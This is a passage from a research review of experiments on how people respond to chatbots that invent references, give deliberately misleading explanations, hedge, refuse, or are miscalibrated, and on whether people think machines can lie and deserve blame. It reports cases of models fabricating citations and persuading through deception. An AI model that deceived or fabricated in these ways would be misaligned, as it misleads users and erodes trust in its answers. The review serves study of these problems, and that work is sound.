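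This is probably because a model can produce an argument for any answer, right or wrong, so an argument for an answer is weak evidence that it is right. If the model also argues against the answer, the reader can compare the two cases, and the case against a wrong answer will often be stronger. Palod and colleagues compare this to academic peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else weighs them.

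People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found a reasoning trace helpful, but only 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. Yet they judged fewer answers correctly when they found the trace helpful (55.8%) than when they found it unhelpful (66.7%).

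The differences between groups are small for an experiment of this size. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is roughly seven judgments and could easily be due to chance. Showing both sides may plausibly help, but a larger experiment is needed to test whether it does.

### Explanations that argue for a falsehood

DeepSeek R1's mistakes were accidental. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT, 2025) tested explanations that the researchers had requested in order to mislead people. The researchers recorded their planned analysis in advance. The 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also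 saw an explanation. About half of the feedback was wrong.

GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it a headline and had it complete the phrase "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", regardless of whether the headline was true. They then ranked the results automatically and checked the facts and logic of the top-ranked ones.

The experiment measured how much people believed headlines, and therefore how accurately they told true ones from false ones. A wrong label alone made people believe false headlines more, with a regression coefficient of 0.71 on the five-point scale, and a misleading explanation added another 0.32. Wrong labels also made people doubt true headlines, and misleading explanations increased that doubt.

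Danry and colleagues also report that misleading explanations changed people's ratings more than accurate ones did. This finding gave the paper its title, but the evidence for it is weaker. The comparison was not preregistered, and it used the size of each change regardless of direction. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can go up by only one point but down by three. If participants leaned towards the truth at the start, misleading explanations had more room to change their ratings, even if they were no more persuasive. The comparison between wrong labels with and without an explanation avoids this problem.

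Some traits that might protect people from being misled did not. Participants who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not detectably harder to mislead. Those who said they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines more after a misleading explanation. People who trusted the AI system more were easier to mislead with a label alone, but trust did not detectably change the extra effect of an explanation.

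People did believe false headlines less when the misleading explanation was logically invalid, meaning that it could be true and the label still wrong. For example, one explanation supported a headline about the television channel Newsmax planning to expand by saying that the channel backed Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both claims could be true without any plan to expand. The drop in belief suggests that at least some people were reading the argument and not just reacting to its presence.

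The group's earlier preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,192 people, about half of whom rated trivia instead of headlines. The trivia results deserve less weight because one sample item treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels as deceptive the correct explanation that black boxes are bright orange.

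### Deliberate deception and accidental fabrication

Deliberate and accidental falsehoods differ in how they are produced but can look identical, so both persuade people through fluent wording, plausible details and reasons that seem to support the conclusion.

Someone who sets out to mislead can produce several versions and keep the most convincing, much as the MIT researchers did. They can also use true claims and leave out an important one. *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, when arguing about the sale of cultured meat, cited a study to claim that it would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 82–87%, but omitted that such a cut is not yet technologically feasible. Looking up the study would not reveal the problem, whereas looking up an invented reference would show that it doesn't exist.

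Lying and making things up overlap in practice, because models told to persuade also invent things. One supported AI companions for teenagers by citing safety protocols that did not exist. Yeo and colleagues tested arguments like these on 602 people and found them more persuasive when they contradicted what a participant already thought. Manipulated information was especially persuasive to people who knew little about the topic. Ten other people thought aloud while reading, and some found the overall story convincing even though they distrusted particular details. Readers may therefore still be persuaded by an argument after spotting a fabricated statistic in it.

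Training may give an accidental fabrication some of the polish of a deliberate lie, even though it was not chosen to suit a particular reader. Palod and colleagues suspect that models learn to write satisfying explanations because developers train them on human approval, and people can approve of an explanation without knowing whether the answer is right. None of these experiments compared deliberate and accidental falsehoods of equal quality, so we don't know which kind people find more convincing.

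### General disclaimers

The simplest way to signal doubt is a notice that applies to everything a chatbot produces. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested one in Germany in October 2023. Their 508 participants read a conversation between a user and a fictional chatbot, ChatAI, about the safety of sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Some first saw a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality.

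The experiment measured stated trust. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's existing attitudes to chatbots mattered far more than the disclaimer.

Many participants seem to have missed the notice, since 55% failed a question about it. But the result was much the same when the researchers left those people out, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. The notice was also vague. An early warning worked well in the 2026 bullshit experiments, but it told students that the author had instructions to disregard the truth. Unknown data sources are much less worrying, and readers may not know what to do about them. Ignoring the notice did no harm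 here, because everything ChatAI had written was correct.

In their second experiment, the researchers showed 1,059 people the same sunscreen information, without a disclaimer, and credited it to either ChatAI or a human scientist. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 and the chatbot's at 5.11. They also found the information more credible when it was credited to the scientist. They trusted both sources more when the text appeared gradually, as in a live chat, than when it appeared all at once.

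People may therefore already make some allowance for the source being a chatbot, in which case they would learn little from a general disclaimer. Neither experiment tested whether anyone would follow the advice, so a disclaimer could still affect how much people rely on a chatbot without affecting how much they say they trust it.

### Refusals

A refusal is a much stronger signal because it applies to one question and leaves the user without an answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 18 questions on topics such as health, law and finance to 599 people in the United States. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the answers beforehand, some accurate and some fabricated at the researchers' request. Depending on the group, the system refused to answer none, two or four of the questions. Some groups also saw a reason for each refusal, either that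 the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that the information it found conflicted.

Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply and, if it gave an answer, how accurate they thought it was. They were most satisfied with accurate answers and least satisfied with refusals. They noticed that something was wrong with the fabrications, rating them about 0.8 points less accurate than the accurate answers on a five-point scale, but still preferred them to refusals.

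Refusing to answer greatly reduced satisfaction. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2 out of 5, close to the minimum. Giving a reason raised the score from 1.23 to 1.91 when the system refused two questions, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when it refused four, which was not a significant difference.

At the end, participants rated the system as a whole on warmth, competence, trustworthiness, usefulness and whether they intended to use it in future. Their combined scores did not differ detectably between the groups in which the system had refused none, two or four of the questions. The exception was people with a strong need for cognitive closure, meaning they like definite answers and dislike ambiguity. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that sometimes did. They were also worse at telling accurate answers from fabrications, so they were more likely to accept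 a false answer.

People judged the answers of a system that sometimes refused to be no more accurate than those of a system that never refused. They had no reason to trust them more, because the researchers rotated the refusals across questions regardless of which ones the models would have got wrong, and half of the remaining answers in every group were fabrications. A chatbot that refused mainly when it would otherwise have been wrong would give more accurate answers to the remaining questions. But users could learn this only by finding out which answers were right, and the participants received no such feedback as they went along.

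Participants also lost nothing by accepting a fabrication. Someone who prefers a doubtful answer about the law to a refusal might feel differently before signing a contract. The study measured satisfaction, perceived accuracy and stated trust, but not reliance.

### Hedged answers and confident mistakes

A chatbot can also say how sure it is of an answer. Models tend to answer decisively rather than hedge, according to research reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026). *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on models as a result, in more than one language.

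In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested how hedged answers to medical questions affected people's reliance and accuracy. Nahar and colleagues report that first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's confidence in the system and their reliance on it. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites this experiment and a later one as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can increase trust, satisfaction and accuracy. These descriptions could both be true if a hedge makes people rely less on the answer it comes with but trust the system more for marking its doubtful answers. Even with hedging, though, Yazan and colleagues note that people with access to the AI answered less accurately overall than people without it.

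Whether a hedge helps depends on whether it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches the chance of being right. A calibrated system that is 70% sure is right about 70% of the time. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied what happens when confidence is misleading. They built a betting game around a simulated AI system, which measured reliance through the size of people's bets and accuracy through how often they judged the system correctly. Each of the 60 rounds worked as follows:

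1. The participant saw a question, the system's answer and its stated confidence. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers.
2. The participant decided whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on that judgment.
3. The game revealed whether the answer was right, and the participant won or lost money.

For one group, the system's confidence was a useful guide throughout. Another group saw ten normal rounds, then five wrong answers given with 70–100% confidence, then 45 more normal rounds. The second group bet 5 cents on average and judged the system correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group. The second group was still betting less near the end of the game.

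A single confident mistake had no significant effect on people's later bets. Three mistakes lowered bets by about 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents. Seven or nine did not lower them any further, though people's earnings kept falling as the number of mistakes rose.

In a third group, the five unusual answers were right but came with only 10–40% confidence. This reduced people's bets much less than confident mistakes did. Yet these participants went on to earn only 4.2 cents per round, close to the 4.0 cents earned by those who saw the confident mistakes and well below the 5.2 cents earned by those who saw neither. They earned less because they stopped using the confidence score as well as they could have.

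*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that people don't always notice on their own when a system's confidence doesn't match its accuracy. They reported almost the same trust whether the confidence was too high or too low. When the researchers helped them see the mismatch, average trust in the confidence scores fell from 4.92 to 4.18 for the overconfident system and from 4.91 to 4.26 for the underconfident one. People may therefore forgive excessive caution mainly because they don't notice it.

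### When admitting ignorance pays

On any single question, users are much less satisfied with a machine that admits ignorance than with one that gives an answer, even a false answer they have some doubts about. A student who never looks up an invented reference will probably be happier with the chatbot that supplied it than with one that said it knew of no study.

People penalize a system less for refusing to answer when it rarely does so and gives a reason. A few refusals don't seem to lower people's opinion of the system, except among those who strongly dislike uncertainty. A general disclaimer barely reduces how much people say they trust the system, but it doesn't seem to make readers more careful.

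People are most likely to reward a machine for admitting doubt when they find out whether its answers were right and have something to lose if they weren't. The betting game met both conditions, and people bet more and earned more when the system's doubts matched its mistakes. Users also do worse when a machine hedges on correct answers. The betting game did not include refusals, and the study that did gave people no feedback or stakes. An experiment that combined refusals with feedback and stakes could test whether users come to prefer a chatbot that refuses only when it would otherwise be wrong.

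## Whether people think a machine can lie and deserve blame

A student who looks up a chatbot's reference and finds that the study doesn't exist has learned only that the reply was false. To call it a lie, she must also suppose, without evidence on the screen, that the chatbot had information to the contrary and meant to mislead her. To blame the chatbot itself, and not just the company behind it, she must believe that it can deserve blame, which she can't tell from the screen either.

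### From a false statement to a mind

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of explaining what something does. Someone taking the physical stance would explain the chatbot's invented reference by the laws that govern currents in a chip. Someone taking the design stance would say that engineers trained the chatbot to produce likely text, and that a plausible title is likely text. Someone taking the intentional stance would treat the chatbot as if it had beliefs and goals, and say it supplied a reference because it wanted to please the student. This last explanation is less accurate than the others but takes much less effort. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) suggests that people explain what robots do this way by default.

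They propose the Slippery Slope hypothesis to explain how people come to blame a machine. People notice, correctly, that the machine pursues a goal. They then credit it with beliefs and desires, and because moral judgment depends heavily on what someone knew and wanted, they end up blaming it. In the moderate version of the hypothesis, this happens automatically, and people no longer credit the machine with beliefs and desires once they stop to think. In the strong version, people mean literally that the machine has beliefs and desires.

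Many philosophers would call it a mistake to blame a machine. On some accounts, to blame someone is to resent them or to try to make them feel sorry, and a robot can't feel sorry. Others doubt that a chatbot can lie at all, since lying normally involves asserting something. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) reports Butlin and Viebahn's view that a speaker can make assertions only if its listeners can sanction it for breaking the rules of assertion. They think current chatbots fail this test. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) sets out a possible reply. If an airport employee makes an assertion by announcing a gate number, then a computer that produces the same words over the same loudspeaker arguably makes one too, since passengers learn the gate number either way.

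### The hotel receptionist

Kneer used a story to test whether ordinary people share these doubts. Ken, a hotel receptionist, thinks the manager is in but tells a guest she is out. Ken was either a human or a robot, and the statement was either false or accidentally true. Kneer described the robot as able to make its own decisions. In every version, Ken had a motive, because the manager was usually busy with paperwork at that time and didn't want to be disturbed.

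The 333 participants in the final sample answered three yes-or-no questions: whether Ken lied, whether Ken intended to deceive the guest, and whether Ken actually did. They also rated how much blame Ken deserved, from 1 to 7. The table's figures for intention and actual deception are derived from Kneer's regression coefficients.

| Participants who said that Ken... | Human, statement false | Robot, statement false | Human, statement true | Robot, statement true |
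|---|---|---|---|---|
| lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| intended to deceive | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

Most people called the statement a lie in all four versions. They blamed the robot about as much as the human, and blamed both less when the statement happened to be true.

Kneer concludes that the ordinary concept of lying applies to artificial agents "in just the same way" as to people. The results support this well for false statements. But when a statement was accidentally true, participants were 19 percentage points less likely to say that the robot meant to deceive than that the human did, a statistically significant difference. They may have judged the human's intention by what he thought, but the robot's partly by the outcome.

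People called the true statement a lie 11 points more often for the human than for the robot. That gap was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that people judged the two alike. Only 143 participants read a version with a true statement, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly higher rate for the robot to a rate about 25 points higher for the human.

When the statement was false, more participants said that Ken lied than said that he intended to deceive, so some apparently thought he lied without that intention. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that they had taken it for an "indifferent lie", in which the speaker doesn't care whether the listener believes him. This differs from bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, where the speaker doesn't care what is true. Ken may not care what the guest believes, but he has a view about where the manager is and says the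 opposite.

### A human, a company and a robot

Ken's lie was small and harmed nobody. Stuart and Kneer studied how people judge a machine that puts others in danger, and they included a company for comparison because people routinely blame companies. Each of their 513 participants read one of twelve versions of a story in which Jarvis manages a farming business's potato fields. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, and either knows this or does not. Then either a dry season leaves many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody is harmed.

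Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered most, accounting for 19% of the variation in wrongness and 22% in blame, excluding variation explained by other factors. Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot made almost no difference to wrongness and accounted for about 4% of the variation in blame.

That 4% came from the robot. Stuart and Kneer report that participants blamed the company about as much as the employee but blamed the robot less, especially when people fell ill. Participants also blamed the robot less when it had made people ill than when, by luck, it had not. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect and suspect that when there are victims, people look for a human who can be held responsible for the harm. In an earlier draft, they also suggested that the purpose of blame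 is to teach, and that people would rather teach the human who caused the damage than the machine.

The effect needs replication before anyone relies on it. It was barely statistically significant when Jarvis knew about the pollution, and not significant when Jarvis didn't know. In the pair's next experiment with the same fertiliser, the outcome did not reliably affect how much people blamed the robot. In the hotel scenario, though, participants blamed the robot more when its statement was actually false.

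Participants also rated whether Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater, which they had to infer because the story left this out. They tended to disagree that Jarvis wanted to, though less firmly when Jarvis knew what the fertiliser would do. Their ratings did not differ detectably between the employee, the company and the robot. These ratings are better evidence than the knowledge ratings that people reason about all three in a similar way, because participants had read in the story what Jarvis knew.

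The results for the company, a subcontractor, also make it harder to infer from blame that people believe machines have minds. People blamed the company as much as the employee, though few can have believed that it has thoughts and feelings as a person does. They can likewise blame a robot without believing that it has a mind.

### When others can take the blame

Participants in the hotel experiment could blame only Ken, so anyone who thought the hotel was at fault for putting a lying robot on the front desk had no way to say so. Researchers who also asked whether other people were to blame found larger differences between humans and machines.

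In *Trust and Responsibility in Human-AI Interaction*, Kneer and Loi (2025) compared trust in an AI system with trust in an equally capable human expert, using experiments with 1,276 participants across five areas where people use AI. They reasoned that someone with well-calibrated trust should trust the two equally. About half of the participants did, though this varied considerably by area. When harm occurred, participants held the human expert more responsible than the AI, but they blamed the AI's supervisors more than the human expert's.

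Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, found a similar pattern when people made ethical decisions with help from a human expert or an AI. Participants accepted the AI's recommendations more often than the human expert's, yet they saw the AI as less responsible and held its programmers and sellers partly responsible instead.

These experiments dealt with harm and difficult decisions, not lies, so they don't contradict the hotel results. But they suggest that Ken the robot and Ken the employee got equal blame partly because there was nobody else to blame. A student who gets a bogus reference from a chatbot can blame the company that released the chatbot, or herself for not checking.

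Kneer and Loi's work is part of NIHAI, a European research project led by Kneer on what people expect of AI speakers. Another of the project's papers, Kneer and Viehoff's *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025), found that people hold AI and humans to different standards in some moral trade-offs. HERA, the research network that supports the project, reports in its summary *NIHAI* that participants were more likely to say that an AI should choose the fair option even if that reduces overall benefit. In a 2026 paper, the project's Cristina Voinea and colleagues argue that companies can bear responsibility for harm to chatbot users because they keep meaningful control over the chatbots after release.

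### Recklessness

Ken had a definite belief, and Jarvis was certain of the pollution in the versions where it knew. Making things up looks more like taking a chance. Criminal law calls a related fault recklessness, which means knowing that an action carries a substantial risk of harm and doing it anyway.

Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), tested whether people see machines as reckless. Their 347 participants read that Jarvis, now always a robot, was aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater and used it regardless. The researchers varied what the robot could do:

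- The simplest version had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. It could hardly interact with people and had no theory of mind, meaning the capacity to work out what others think and feel.
- The middle version had the missing concepts, could use language and formed hypotheses about people's mental states.
- The most advanced version also had something like emotions. It learned "distress", for example, by associating it with a low battery or an overheated motor.

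Participants were much less willing to say that the simplest robot knew it was putting people's health at risk, and they blamed it less. The middle and advanced robots did not differ detectably on either measure, so there was no sign that the imitation emotions mattered. Participants judged the action about equally wrong whichever robot took it, so they seem to have thought that a machine can do something wrong even if it is too simple to blame.

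Kneer and Stuart conclude that theory of mind is the threshold for blame. The experiment can't quite show this, because the middle robot gained several things at once. Perhaps having the concept of human health was enough, since it is hard to see how a robot without that concept could know that health was at risk. Either way, people would probably think a modern chatbot is past the threshold, since it can discuss pollution, illness and people's feelings at length.

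Participants also judged the farming company, and thought it more wrong and more reckless for the company to leave its fields to the simplest robot. They tended to blame the company more in that case too, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The paper's claim that a more sophisticated machine takes blame away from its owner is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

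### How close recklessness comes to bullshit

Recklessness is the fault in these robot stories that most resembles bullshit. Both the reckless robot and the bullshitter give too little weight to something important, though the robot doesn't intend to poison anyone and the bullshitter need not intend to make anyone believe something false.

But Jarvis neglected the health of the people nearby, whereas a bullshitter neglects the truth. Jarvis had an estimate of the risk and may well have calculated it carefully. A bullshitter may never have considered whether his statement could be false, in which case he isn't aware of a risk and so isn't reckless in the legal sense, though he may be careless. Jarvis also made no statement and hid nothing, while Frankfurt's bullshitter hides that he doesn't much care whether what he says is true. People blamed Jarvis over poisoned water, and we can't assume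 that they would react the same way to a made-up journal title.

An experiment on effort may come closer to Frankfurt's idea that the fault lies in not trying. Van der Woerdt and Haselager, whose work Stuart and Kneer review, compared robots that seemed to fail at a task for lack of effort with robots that seemed to fail for lack of ability. People blamed the apparently lazy robots more and attributed to them more of the mental properties associated with agency. If this carries over to speech, a chatbot that could have searched for a study but made one up should attract more blame than one that had no means of searching. It could also explain why the same fabrication can look like a competence violation to one user and an integrity violation to another, because they may disagree about whether the chatbot could have done better.

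### What a speaker needs before making a claim

Philosophers have long discussed a fault in speech that falls short of lying. Marsili and Kneer quote Augustine, who thought that a speaker who doesn't lie is still at fault if "he accounts an unknown thing for a known", even if it is true. Modern philosophers debate norms of assertion, the rules for when it is appropriate to state something. A demanding rule requires the speaker to know that the statement is true, and a slightly weaker one requires only that it be true. Other philosophers think good reasons for believing it are enough, and a few would let people assert whatever they believe.

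In *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, Kneer (2021) tested which rule people apply to human speakers. In the first story, Bob has good reason to think his colleague Jill drives an American car, but she has switched to a German one. Between 75% and 83% of participants in each country thought Bob should still say she drives an American car. In the second, a woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he tells her gate 24. At least 96% in each country accepted his answer when he had found the flight on the departures list. When he couldn't find it and was going on a hunch, only 12% of Americans, 7% of Germans and 2% of Japanese accepted it.

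Kneer concludes that a speaker needs good reasons but doesn't have to be right. However, *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* presents two preregistered experiments in support of a rule that assertions should be true. Truth also made some difference in Kneer's data. In Germany, every participant accepted Bob's statement when it was true, compared with 75% when it was false.

Even so, whether a speaker had a sound reason or only a hunch affected people's judgments far more than whether the claim was true. If people hold chatbots to the same rule, they would be fairly tolerant of one that repeats a mistake from a good source, but would object to one that invents a reference, even if a study with that title turns out to exist. Kneer's explanation is that people object to unjustified claims that show "a certain disregard for truth", which is close to Frankfurt's account of bullshit.

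Carlos is closer to a bullshitting chatbot than Jarvis is, because his fault concerns a statement and the evidence for it. But Carlos is human, and about four in five or more participants in each group thought he believed what he said. That makes him overconfident, whereas a bullshitter may have no belief either way. An information robot that fails to find the flight and names a gate anyway would be a better test.

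The University of Graz's *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI)* describes a project that plans to study what people expect of AI speakers in several languages and cultures, and whether their expectations depend on how much of a mind they attribute to the machine. HERA lists several experiments comparing chatbots with human speakers as ongoing, with papers in preparation. The project's published results concern trust, responsibility, fairness and fake news, so they don't yet establish what people think a chatbot must know before it states something.

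### What the stories tell their readers

The main objection to applying these experiments to chatbots is that participants read what the robot thinks, while a chatbot's user has to guess. Stuart and Kneer treat the ratings of Jarvis's knowledge partly as a check that participants took in the words "Jarvis knows this". A student who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the chatbot had contrary information is mostly considering other possibilities, which the hotel experiment doesn't address.

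The objection applies to belief more than to intention. Readers of the hotel story weren't told that Ken meant to deceive the guest, but 85% of those who read about the robot's false statement inferred it. This was easy to infer, though, because the story included a motive, the manager's wish not to be disturbed. An invented reference has no obvious motive, so the student could just as well conclude that the software had gone wrong.

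The robots in these stories are also unlike the chatbots people know. In their draft, Stuart and Kneer worry that participants may have imagined futuristic, humanlike machines, which it would be more appropriate to describe as knowing things. Kneer published the hotel experiment in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, so his participants were not judging a program they used every day.

People are much more sceptical when researchers ask them outright whether a machine has a mind. Jaime Banks, whose work Stuart and Kneer describe, gave people standard tests of how they interpret others' behaviour. Participants attributed mental states to a robot as readily as to a human who behaved the same way. But when Banks asked directly whether the robot had a mind, roughly 60% said no. If that figure and Kneer's 92% held for the same group, at least 52% would say that the robot lied but had no mind.

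### Literal belief, pretence or following the story

These answers may be consistent if people don't mean "lied" or "knew" literally when they talk about robots. Stuart and Kneer tested this with the fertiliser story. After the main questions, participants saw four statements on one screen and rated how much they agreed with each: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that Jarvis "knew" about it (in scare quotes), that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. If people were speaking figuratively about the robot's knowledge, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot. They showed no such preference, and Stuart and Kneer take this as support for the strong version of their hypothesis, that people mean these statements literally.

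Two features weaken the test. Participants rated every statement and never had to choose between them, so someone who thought "had information" was the most accurate could also agree with "knew". The story also used the word "knows", so agreeing that Jarvis knew was just the correct answer to a question about the text.

The test also doesn't rule out pretence. Susanne Schmetkamp, whom Stuart and Kneer cite, argues that people understand artificial agents much as they understand fictional characters. Stuart and Kneer reply that participants would then have chosen the scare quotes. But readers of a detective story will agree, without scare quotes, that Sherlock Holmes knew who the murderer was, even though they are sure Holmes never existed.

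Participants may simply have accepted the story's description of the robot and reasoned from there. This probably explains most of the knowledge ratings, but not all of the results. Every version of the recklessness story described Jarvis as aware of the risk of pollution, yet participants resisted saying that the simplest robot knew it was endangering people's health. They evidently considered whether such a machine could know that.

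Kneer also mentions an experiment with Elzė Mikalonytė on paintings by an AI-driven agent. Even participants who accepted a painting as art were unwilling to say that the agent had wanted to make a painting or believed that it was making one. This suggests that people don't generally believe such machines have minds like ours. They may instead use words like "know" and "intend" when these help them make sense of what a machine has done, without deciding what is going on inside it.

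Such words may be especially hard to avoid in conversation. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that we can't make sense of our exchanges with chatbots unless we hold the chatbots themselves, and not only their owners, to what they say. A student who types "Are you sure that study exists?" is treating the chatbot as answerable for its claim. She might even feel let down by the reply and still insist that there is nobody there to blame.

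## How people judge a chatbot that makes things up

Someone who catches a real chatbot inventing something can judge it only by the false answer, perhaps an apology, and what they already believe about chatbots. Researchers have studied people's reactions through interviews, user surveys and stories about realistic mistakes. People don't seem to get much angrier about an invented answer than about an ordinary error, and most don't think the chatbot meant to mislead anyone. But an invented answer may make them doubt the next answer more than an ordinary error would.

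### An invented reference and a wrong booking time

The closest comparison between fabrication and ordinary error comes from a study of apologies. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people online three stories in which a user named Alice catches a chatbot in a mistake:

- Fabrication: Alice asks for a reference on mindfulness and productivity. The chatbot gives her authors, a title and a journal, and she discovers that the article doesn't exist.
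- Factual error: the chatbot gives the wrong time for a reservation, apparently because it mixed up time zones.
- Bias: Alice says she likes solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. She asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy.

Each time, the chatbot apologised and corrected itself, and Alice was satisfied. Every participant saw all three stories. For each mistake, they rated three statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that they would be angry, that they would not use the chatbot again, and that they would trust it to answer correctly next time. The researchers averaged the first two ratings into a measure of severity. They analysed the trust rating separately because the three ratings did not correlate strongly enough to form one scale.

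The invented reference scored 3.69 for severity, the wrong booking time 3.43 and the biased suggestion 3.27. These differences were not statistically significant (p = .08). All three averages were below the midpoint of 4, so people leaned slightly against being angry or leaving.

Participants were, however, more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong booking time than after the invented reference (p = .0016) or the biased suggestion (p < .05). Trust did not differ detectably between the invented reference and the biased suggestion, so fabrication was not the only mistake that reduced trust in the chatbot.

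Participants also commented on each mistake in their own words. The table shows how often some of the themes came up.

| Theme of the comment | Invented reference | Wrong booking time |
|---|---|---|
| Trust depends on how the chatbot performs in future | 20% | 12% |
| Loss of trust | 18% | 9% |
| Plans to use chatbots differently | 15% | 9% |
| A major error | 8% | 9% |
| The user may have caused it | 4% | 12% |

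About the same share called each mistake major, but twice as many expressed a loss of trust after the invented reference. These shares are only roughly comparable because the researchers did not find the same themes for every mistake. For example, 18% called the booking mistake minor, but the researchers did not report that theme for the reference.

Ashktorab and colleagues also write that fabrication was the mistake most likely to make participants stop using the chatbot, but their ratings don't quite support this. The statement about not using it again was part of the severity measure, whose scores did not differ significantly, and the result they cite is about trust in the next answer.

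### How people can be no angrier but less trusting

People can stop trusting a chatbot without being angry at it, because anger is a reaction to what has already happened and trust depends on what they expect next. One participant wrote, "I wouldn't be angry at the chatbot because it's one mistake", but added that they probably wouldn't use it again because they would expect another. For someone like this, averaging anger and the wish to leave gives a middling severity score that describes neither. The two ratings were also less closely related for the invented reference than for the other mistakes. Their reliability, a measure of agreement that usually runs from 0 to 1, was 0.66 for the reference and about 0.80 for the others.

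The cause of a chatbot's mistake determines what the mistake implies about the next answer. A chatbot that mixes up time zones may still be reliable about history, but one that invents a reference may produce something plausible whenever it lacks an answer, whatever the subject. Suppose that time zones matter in one of a user's 50 questions, that the chatbot lacks a good source for one in five, and that it gets half of each kind wrong. Confusion about time zones would spoil 1% of its answers, and invention would spoil 10%. A user could therefore have good reason to trust the chatbot less after an invented reference than after a time zone error, even if both were equally annoying.

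It is also possible that people found the fabrication more severe but the study failed to detect the difference. The invented reference had the highest severity score, and a p-value of .08 is compatible with a small real difference.

Research on other AI systems doesn't settle how closely the loss of trust depends on the severity of the error. The University at Buffalo (2025) describes a study in which more than 300 working adults considered workplace scenarios. They tended to forgive an AI's small mistakes, especially if the researchers had presented it as competent, but a major mistake sharply reduced their trust however the AI had been presented. Freel et al. (2025), who tested how 364 people reacted to an image classifier's errors, report that earlier studies disagree. Some suggest that any noticeable error reduces trust by about the same amount. Others suggest that the reduction depends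 on how easily people can detect the error and how they interpret it. This second view fits the results for Alice's chatbot better.

### What one story per mistake leaves open

Ashktorab and colleagues used only one story for each kind of mistake, so they can't separate the effect of fabrication from the effects of other features of the story. Alice wanted the reference for research, where a false source could embarrass her, while the reservation was an everyday matter. She could check the booking time against her own memory but had to look up the article. Some participants also thought the user might have caused the booking mistake, which would be a reason to judge the chatbot less harshly.

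The corrections differed too. Alice could recognise the right booking time when she saw it, but she accepted the chatbot's replacement for the invented reference without looking it up. Participants who had just seen the first reference turn out to be false might reasonably have doubted the second.

The apologies may also have influenced the ratings. In one version, the chatbot said it made the booking mistake because it hadn't accounted for the time difference, which explains only that mistake. For the invented reference, it said that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. That would apply to all its answers, so anyone who believed the explanation had a reason to expect more mistakes, whatever they thought of fabrication itself.

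A fairer comparison would use the same request in both cases, with the chatbot either inventing an article or misreporting what a real one found. Repeating the comparison on different topics would show whether the result depended on fabrication or on the topic of mindfulness research.

### Whether people see an intention

Alice's story didn't specify whether the chatbot had tried to find a real article. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, agree with Hicks, Humphries and Slater that a chatbot's false statements show indifference to truth and are not lies. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz also worked on the apology study, but it had no question about whether participants agreed with this view.

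Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, came closer to asking how people judge a chatbot that makes things up. Banks interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them seven fictional conversations with a chatbot. In the conversation about dishonesty, a user is planning a trip to Hawaii, and the chatbot recommends a hotel inside a volcano, rainbow-coloured sand and a rare flying dog.

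Fifteen people called this bad behaviour. Nine had mixed or unclear views, mostly because they found it funny or thought the user knew the chatbot's suggestions were untrue. The other four called it good. They found the chatbot creative and helpful, and hadn't noticed that its suggestions were false.

Of the 15 who called it bad, 11 described untrue or mistaken output in words that didn't suggest an intention, which Banks classed as hallucination. Five also used words that did suggest one, such as lying or misleading, and all five were among those 11.

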